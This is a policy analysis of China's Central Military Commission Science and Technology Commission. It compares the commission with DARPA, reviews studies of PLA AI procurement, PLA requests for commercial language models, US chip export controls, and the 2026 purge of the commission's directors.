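The United States founded DARPA in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. The agency has no laboratories of its own. About a hundred programme managers, most of whom stay for three to five years, choose hard problems, hire outside teams to work on them and stop paying the teams that make no progress. Writers have compared the commission with DARPA for years. The lawyer Kim Kyung-jin's self-published report *Science and Technology Commission of the CMC*, from July 2026, has a chapter titled "The Reality and Limits of China's Answer to DARPA".

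There is a reasonable case for comparing the commission with DARPA, since both look for new technology and pay others to develop it. Since 2016 the commission has been separate from both the armed services and the weapons buyers, so it can in principle back an idea that neither of them wants. Its contests also resemble DARPA's Grand Challenges, the 2004 and 2005 races that helped start the self-driving car industry. A contest lets an unknown team win on performance, which matters in a system that favours large state companies.

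The commission resembles DARPA less closely in how it selects projects. DARPA is part of the Defense Department, so its independence is mainly its managers' freedom to choose projects. The commission's public record mentions no comparable managers. The special zone works through an "expert group". No public source explains how the group reaches its decisions, but a panel is less likely than a single manager to back an idea that most specialists dismiss.

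The commission's budget is secret, but its grants give a rough idea of scale. If each of the 403 directions in the 173 call had produced one grant of the maximum 3 million yuan, the total would have been about 1.2 billion yuan ($180 million), spread over up to three years. DARPA spends roughly $4 billion a year. A grant of 3 million yuan can pay for a small laboratory team but not for an experimental aircraft. The total for the call could be higher if several teams won grants for the same direction, and the field fund is only one part of the commission's spending.

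The evidence on tolerance of failure is mixed. A request for delivery in 6 to 12 months leaves little room for an idea that may not work. De La Bruyère compares the Rapid Response Small Group not with DARPA but with the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that adapts commercial products for military use. The PLA does have a fund for risky ideas, called "rapid support" (快速支持). According to the Nanchang guide, it gives researchers 200,000 to 500,000 yuan to find out within a year whether an original concept is sound, and another 1 to 2 million if it is. The fund has no price review or midway checks. This is the most DARPA-like scheme in the guide, but the PLA advertises it on its weapons procurement website, and the guide does not connect it with the commission.

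Unlike DARPA, the commission also has duties in strategy and military-civil fusion policy. These duties could make it more influential than DARPA, but they take up time that a pure research agency would spend on projects.

Tai Ming Cheung's studies suggest that the larger obstacles lie outside the commission. *Strengths and Weaknesses of China's Defense Industry and Acquisition System* (Cheung 2017) describes a defence industry in which a few state-owned groups face little competition for major weapons, while responsibility for projects is split among many agencies. Contractors could traditionally charge their costs plus a 5% profit, which made this worse. A company paid this way earns more from an expensive weapon than from a cheap one, so it has little reason to adopt a cleverly designed drone from a Shenzhen start-up. The commission can pay for the prototype, but the Equipment Development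 Department and the services decide whether to buy the drone.

*How China's Defense Innovation System Is Advancing the Country's Military Technological Rise* (Cheung, 2018) credits the system for the country's progress, and Cheung (2025) calls the current national approach a "Strong, Authoritarian, Mobilizational and Innovation" model. Such a system can concentrate money and people on goals its leaders have already chosen, as China did with nuclear weapons and satellites. DARPA's method is meant for situations in which leaders don't know which goals to choose. The commission may therefore be an attempt to add some of DARPA's freedom to a system that works on quite different principles.

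### The Steering Committee's claim to the title

The other candidate for a Chinese counterpart to DARPA is the CMC's Steering Committee on Military Scientific Research. Asia Times reported that CCTV revealed the committee's existence in July 2017, in a documentary on military reform that also highlighted DARPA's role in developing new technology. The comparison spread quickly through a *South China Morning Post* report, which UPI (2017) relayed, and a Chinese newspaper report, which Chinascope's *Global Times: China Established New Military Organization for High-Tech Weaponry* summarises.

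The Steering Committee has a better claim than the commission to be called China's DARPA, if the test is which body China's own media compared with the agency. Its known duties are much less distinctive. Wu Qian said that it would help manage the strategy for scientific development and coordinate work with civilian contractors, which is close to what he had said about the commission in 2016. DefenseMirror's *China Sets Up New Defense Research Agency* (2017) adds that, according to the documentary, the two bodies would lead military innovation together. The press reports list stealth aircraft and electromagnetic cannons among the Steering Committee's concerns, but they don't mention programme managers, grants or contests.

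The 173 Program also casts doubt on Yatsuzuka's suggestion that the commission handles applied research and the Steering Committee handles basic research, because a fund for new principles and concepts is basic research. The commission looks more like a research agency than the Steering Committee does, because only the commission has known calls for proposals and contests.

### Other bodies' calls, and the limits of notices

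Other bodies also issue calls for defence research that are easily mistaken for the commission's. In July 2018 SASTIND invited universities to apply for grants in fields including machine learning and human-computer interaction. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated the call as *Project to Strengthen Development of the Defense Technology Industry*. Shenzhen's defence industry office later offered up to 30 million yuan for a single project in fields that included AI, according to its call for applicants, ten times the 173 fund's largest grant. The most recent example is a 2026 contest covering AI, unmanned systems and quantum technology. The organiser, 中国电子信息产业发展研究院, sent *关于举办2026新域新质创新大赛的预通知* (2026) to seven universities with long-standing ties to the defence industry. The contest comes under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and is billed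 as the first in the country devoted to "new-domain, new-quality" capabilities.

A notice that names the commission is good evidence of what the commission wanted at that date, who could apply and sometimes how much a single project could receive. It does not give total spending, include the secret topics or show whether anything worked. De La Bruyère's 57 requests come without a list of winners, so a request for a drone that recognises targets may have led to a working product, a failed prototype or no bids.

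Patents could have filled part of this gap. In 2024, six agencies, including SASTIND and the Equipment Development Department, drew up a scheme that requires state-funded researchers to declare which project paid for their work when they apply for a patent. The rule covers military research, and secret projects have their own filing system. But the declarations are for the government's internal use and are not public for the time being, according to Peking University's notice to its staff (2024).

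## Contracts, chip controls and dismissals: what outside records show

The PLA often posts a notice when it awards a contract, so purchasing records can show who won and for how much, which the commission's calls for proposals leave out. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has published three studies of such records. They give the best public picture of the AI that Chinese military buyers order, but none of the contracts in them is known to trace back to the commission. Personnel records concern the commission more directly. Both of its directors have disappeared from the national academies' lists of members, and in 2026 the Party expelled the second, Vice Admiral Zhao Xiaozhe.

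### AI contracts in 2020

For *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy collected 66,207 notices that PLA units and state-owned arms makers published between 30 March and 1 December 2020. The notices included 18,354 public awards of equipment contracts. The researchers searched the contract names for 14 keywords, such as "intelligent", "unmanned" and "algorithm", and found 523 matches. They discarded 180 that had little to do with AI, such as contracts for military education that matched the word "learning". That left 343 contracts, or 1.9% of the public awards.

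The largest group, 121 contracts, was for intelligent or autonomous vehicles, mostly aircraft. Another 63 were for intelligence and surveillance, 38 for maintenance and logistics, and 29 for information and electronic warfare. The army spent $900,000 on "drone swarm targets". A university belonging to the Strategic Support Force bought software to sort public opinion on the internet. The notices give few technical details, so Fedasiuk and colleagues could not tell how much machine learning many of the "intelligent" vehicles used.

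Most of the contracts were small. Among the 205 with a stated price, the average was $240,000 and the largest was $3 million. To estimate total spending on AI, Fedasiuk and colleagues took China's official 2021 defence budget of $209 billion and assumed that 41% of it, about $86 billion, went on equipment. Applying the 1.9% share to that gives $1.6 billion a year. They call this a minimum estimate, because the most expensive AI projects are probably secret and much of the money goes into research.

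The estimate may not be a true floor, because it treats AI's share of contracts as its share of spending, which overstates the total if AI contracts are smaller than average. The estimate also depends on whose contracts are counted. Arms makers, research institutes and regional commands awarded most of the contracts in the sample. Among the PLA's five service branches, about one public contract in 20 was for AI, and applying the same method to that share would give $4.3 billion.

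Fedasiuk and colleagues identified 273 suppliers. Most were private technology companies founded after 2010, and only 8% appeared on US export control or sanctions lists.

### AI contracts in 2023 and 2024

CSET's next study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), examined who was winning AI-related contracts from the PLA. It used keywords and a language model to find 2,857 AI-related awards that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The 2,090 awards with a stated value totaled $535.5 million. Both years have full data only for May through December, and the number of awards in those months rose from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024.

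Altogether 1,560 organisations won at least one contract. McFaul and colleagues concentrated on the 338 that won two or more:

| Type of supplier | Contracts won | Total stated value | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | Not given here | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Companies that report no state ownership | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| Universities and research institutes | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |

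The established suppliers still won the most contracts, led by the Chinese Academy of Sciences and its institutes with 92 and the state electronics group CETC with 90. Among companies without declared state ownership, iFlytek Digital won the most, with 20, including one for a speech-processing and translation system and another for a decision aid. Universities often did applied work. Harbin Engineering University, for example, won a contract to develop a model for swarms of underwater vehicles that hold their own formation.

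McFaul and colleagues see signs of the competition that military-civil fusion was meant to create. Companies without declared state ownership won 61% of the contracts they bid for, against 63% for state-owned ones. But each notice lists only the three most competitive bids, so these win rates leave out bids that ranked fourth or lower. Some companies counted as private also have undeclared ties to the state. McFaul and colleagues leave open whether the policy caused this competition.

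A third study, *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026) by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, examined requests for proposals rather than awards. It covered more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the same two years, concentrating on command, intelligence, cyber operations and targeting. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others were for software to predict unrest from news and social media, to find American ships and submarines, and to make and detect deepfakes. Many had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, even shorter than those of the commission's Rapid Response Small Group, and none was for a major weapons system. Probasco and colleagues think many were experiments. Many requests also required bidders to have been in business for at least three years, which shuts out new companies.

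The Pentagon, which reports to Congress on the Chinese military every year, says the PLA plans to paralyse an enemy by striking the communications, sensors and command systems that hold its forces together, according to a summary by Probasco and colleagues. AI would help to find the weak points. This account is more concrete than most Chinese writing on intelligentized warfare, but it does not identify which CMC organ is responsible for developing the tools.

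### Why the commission is hard to find in the records

McFaul and colleagues classify the sellers but not the buyers. Probasco and colleagues withhold their source documents because they are sensitive and no longer online, so readers can't look up who issued a request. Fedasiuk and colleagues do name some buyers. Of these, the Academy of Military Sciences is the closest to the commission, since it is also under the CMC. It ordered simulation software for "intelligent satellites" in August 2020, but nothing in their description of the notice connects the order with the commission.

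Much of the remaining evidence is secret. About a quarter of the notices from 2020 were marked confidential or secret, and the two later datasets contain no classified documents. The commission may also leave few records because it funds research while others do most of the buying. Its absence from these records is therefore weak evidence that it does little for military AI.

### DeepSeek, Qwen and other commercial models

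More recent purchasing records have come out through the US Congress. On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report, which the latter announced as *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). Its main subject is American companies' use of Chinese "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The committees also looked at PLA purchasing notices for the same models, and IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes several of them:

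- In October 2024 the PLA wanted GLM, a model family from the Beijing company Zhipu, for a military office network.
- In January 2026 it sought servers for an "intelligent command information system" that could run both DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen.
- In May 2026 it asked for comments on a project to write software and build AI agents with DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax, all on a network with no internet connection.
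- On 2 July 2026 it requested DeepSeek or Qwen to help doctors with medical records and clinical decisions.
- On 10 July 2026 it specified DeepSeek for a cyber training range, where the model was to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".

These are requests, and the committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. IANS attributes the notices only to "the military", so they can't be assigned to the commission or any other CMC organ. The notices also don't show that the developers cooperated, since a military unit can download an open-weight model without asking the company that made it.

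The committees also reported that people associated with a cyber intelligence bureau of the PLA's Cyberspace Force had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. They had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and the company, but did not say what the visitors discussed. The Republican chairmen of both committees were arguing for restrictions on Chinese models, so they had a reason to stress military links. The purchasing notices are more credible because they are the PLA's own documents and fit the earlier CSET findings.

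If PLA units can adapt commercial models, the commission has less reason to fund its own general-purpose language model. Its money might be more useful for what companies don't supply, such as military data, testing and the links between software and weapons, but whether it funds these is unknown.

### Nvidia chips and export controls

All these models need powerful chips, and the United States has tried to keep the best ones out of China. It bars exports of chips above certain performance levels to the whole country, and it requires licences for sales to organisations on its Entity List. The CSET studies show that the list alone would miss most of the PLA's suppliers. The performance limits began in October 2022 and stopped sales of Nvidia's A100, a chip widely used for AI. Nvidia then sold China a modified version, the A800, until the United States tightened the rules in 2023. Billman's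 *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* (June 2026) reports that American officials confirmed in new guidance that the 2023 controls still cover companies headquartered in China and their subsidiaries abroad.

The PLA kept looking for the chips anyway. John Costello, a former White House cyber official, studied records from 2019 to 2025 for the data company WireScreen and found cyber warfare units and institutes on the Entity List among the buyers. Some used shell companies, some rented computing power, and some bought "domestic" Chinese servers with American chips inside. WireScreen reports that the A100 appears in 177 records, more than any other model. In *China's Procurement of Restricted NVIDIA AI Chips*, Exovera identifies the CMC's Logistics Support Department as a buyer. That department is separate from the Science and Technology Commission.

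There is less evidence from 2026. The January notice for servers to run Qwen and DeepSeek shows continuing demand for computing power but, as IANS describes it, does not specify US chips. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* cites testimony by the Trump administration's nominee to lead the National Security Agency that the PLA was "aggressively" seeking US chips.

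Supporters of the controls point to how much China still depends on American hardware. Billman cites Epoch AI's finding that over 90% of 130 language models released in China between 2017 and 2024 were trained on Western chips. Probasco and colleagues found PLA requests for Nvidia and AMD chips and for models trained on American hardware. They conclude that looser controls would help the PLA. McFaul and Bresnick made the same case in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (April 2026), shortly before a House committee took up bills to tighten the rules. WireScreen's records contain failed tenders and shortages, so the controls have had some effect.

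Critics doubt that the controls have a large or useful effect. Billman cites an estimate that smugglers brought about 140,000 American chips into China in 2024. Tom's Hardware, in *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post Washington export controls*, argues that the restrictions helped Chinese chipmakers grow. An earlier CSET policy brief warned that either a limited crackdown on military suppliers or a full embargo on AI chips could harm American interests. It recommended better intelligence and new controls based on the chips themselves. Beijing might have pursued self-sufficiency anyway. The House Select Committee, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *US Congressional Committee accuses China of using smuggling and industrial-scale fraud* (2026), believes that Beijing wants "control of the full AI stack".

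Nvidia's spokesman, John Rizzo, defended the company by saying that advanced AI systems usually need at least a hundred thousand chips, far more than the PLA's purchasing records show. That is a good reply to the claim that the PLA is training its own frontier models, but it is less convincing about running a finished model, which takes far fewer chips. A unit that wants DeepSeek on an isolated network may need only a few servers, and small orders are the easiest to smuggle or to fill with Chinese chips. The controls probably slow the commercial laboratories that train the models more than the units that use them. In that case, they would affect the PLA later, through weaker Chinese models.

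### Zhao Xiaozhe and Liu Guozhi

Zhao, who succeeded Liu Guozhi as director, is an engineer who specialised in command and control systems, an area where the PLA has shown some of its strongest interest in AI. He taught at the Dalian Naval Academy, joined the navy in 2005 and became a deputy director of the commission in June 2018. On 18 August 2026, Caixin (2026) reported in *中国工程院撤下军委科技委原主任、海军中将赵晓哲院士简历* that the Chinese Academy of Engineering had removed Zhao's name and biography from its website that month, and that Liu's name had also gone from the Chinese Academy of Sciences' list.

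At its meeting from 26 to 29 October, the Party's Central Committee approved the CMC's findings on Zhao and confirmed the Politburo's earlier decision to expel him from the Party. The meeting's communiqué, *中国共产党第二十届中央委员会第五次全体会议公报* (2026), lists him among 16 military figures whose "serious violations of discipline and law" the CMC had investigated, but gives no details of what he did.

It gives no job titles for the officers either, and news outlets disagree about Zhao's. Caixin calls him a former director, while Radio Free Asia (2026), in *五中全会公布处分大批军工领导 学者:或与张又侠有关*, calls him a deputy director. Caixin is more likely to be right, because its article is about the commission's two successive directors, and Zhao's earlier post would explain the other title. Radio Free Asia's list also mistakenly includes Fang Yongxiang twice, with different jobs. Neither outlet names a successor to Zhao. Caixin's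 phrase "the previous two directors" might mean that someone has already replaced him, or only that he has left.

The evidence against Liu is much weaker. His name is missing from a list, and Caixin's report gives no reason. His absence from the October communiqué doesn't clear him, because the Central Committee confirms expulsions of its own members and Liu, unlike Zhao, was not on the current committee. He belonged to the previous one, elected in 2017.

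The same meeting punished 18 civilians, including senior figures from the state nuclear, missile, space and shipbuilding groups. Lin Ying-yu, a military scholar at Tamkang University in Taiwan, told Radio Free Asia that the fall of the defence-industry figures was probably linked to Zhang Youxia, the purged general who once ran the General Armament Department. Lin inferred this from Zhang's career and offered no evidence about Zhao in particular. The link would be more plausible for Liu, who had worked in that department, than for Zhao, who joined the commission two years after the department closed.

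### What the purge may do to research

The purge could disrupt the commission. Officials who expect an investigation have good reason to delay grants and avoid risky projects, and a new director may want to review what Zhao approved. The commission also depends on the attention of the CMC's leaders, and the only ones left are Xi and Zhang Shengmin, whose field is Party discipline. The next Party Congress, due in the second half of 2027, is the most likely occasion to fill the empty seats.

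The space and shipbuilding suppliers that lost senior leaders each won at least 26 of the AI contracts in McFaul and colleagues' sample. Lin asks whether so much corruption means that companies cut corners in making weapons or that something went wrong in developing them. If either happened, the damage to research began well before the arrests, and the purge might eventually repair some of it.

The leadership purge may have little effect on laboratories, because the commission does not run them and they get much of their work through small contracts from many different buyers. The PLA also kept requesting AI after Zhang Youxia's removal in January 2026, in notices from May and July. But units may have planned those purchases long before, and none is known to be the commission's. The commission's own programmes would provide better evidence. If the purge has disrupted them, new calls under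 the 173 Program should become rarer or arrive late, but outsiders could see this only in the small part of the fund that is open.
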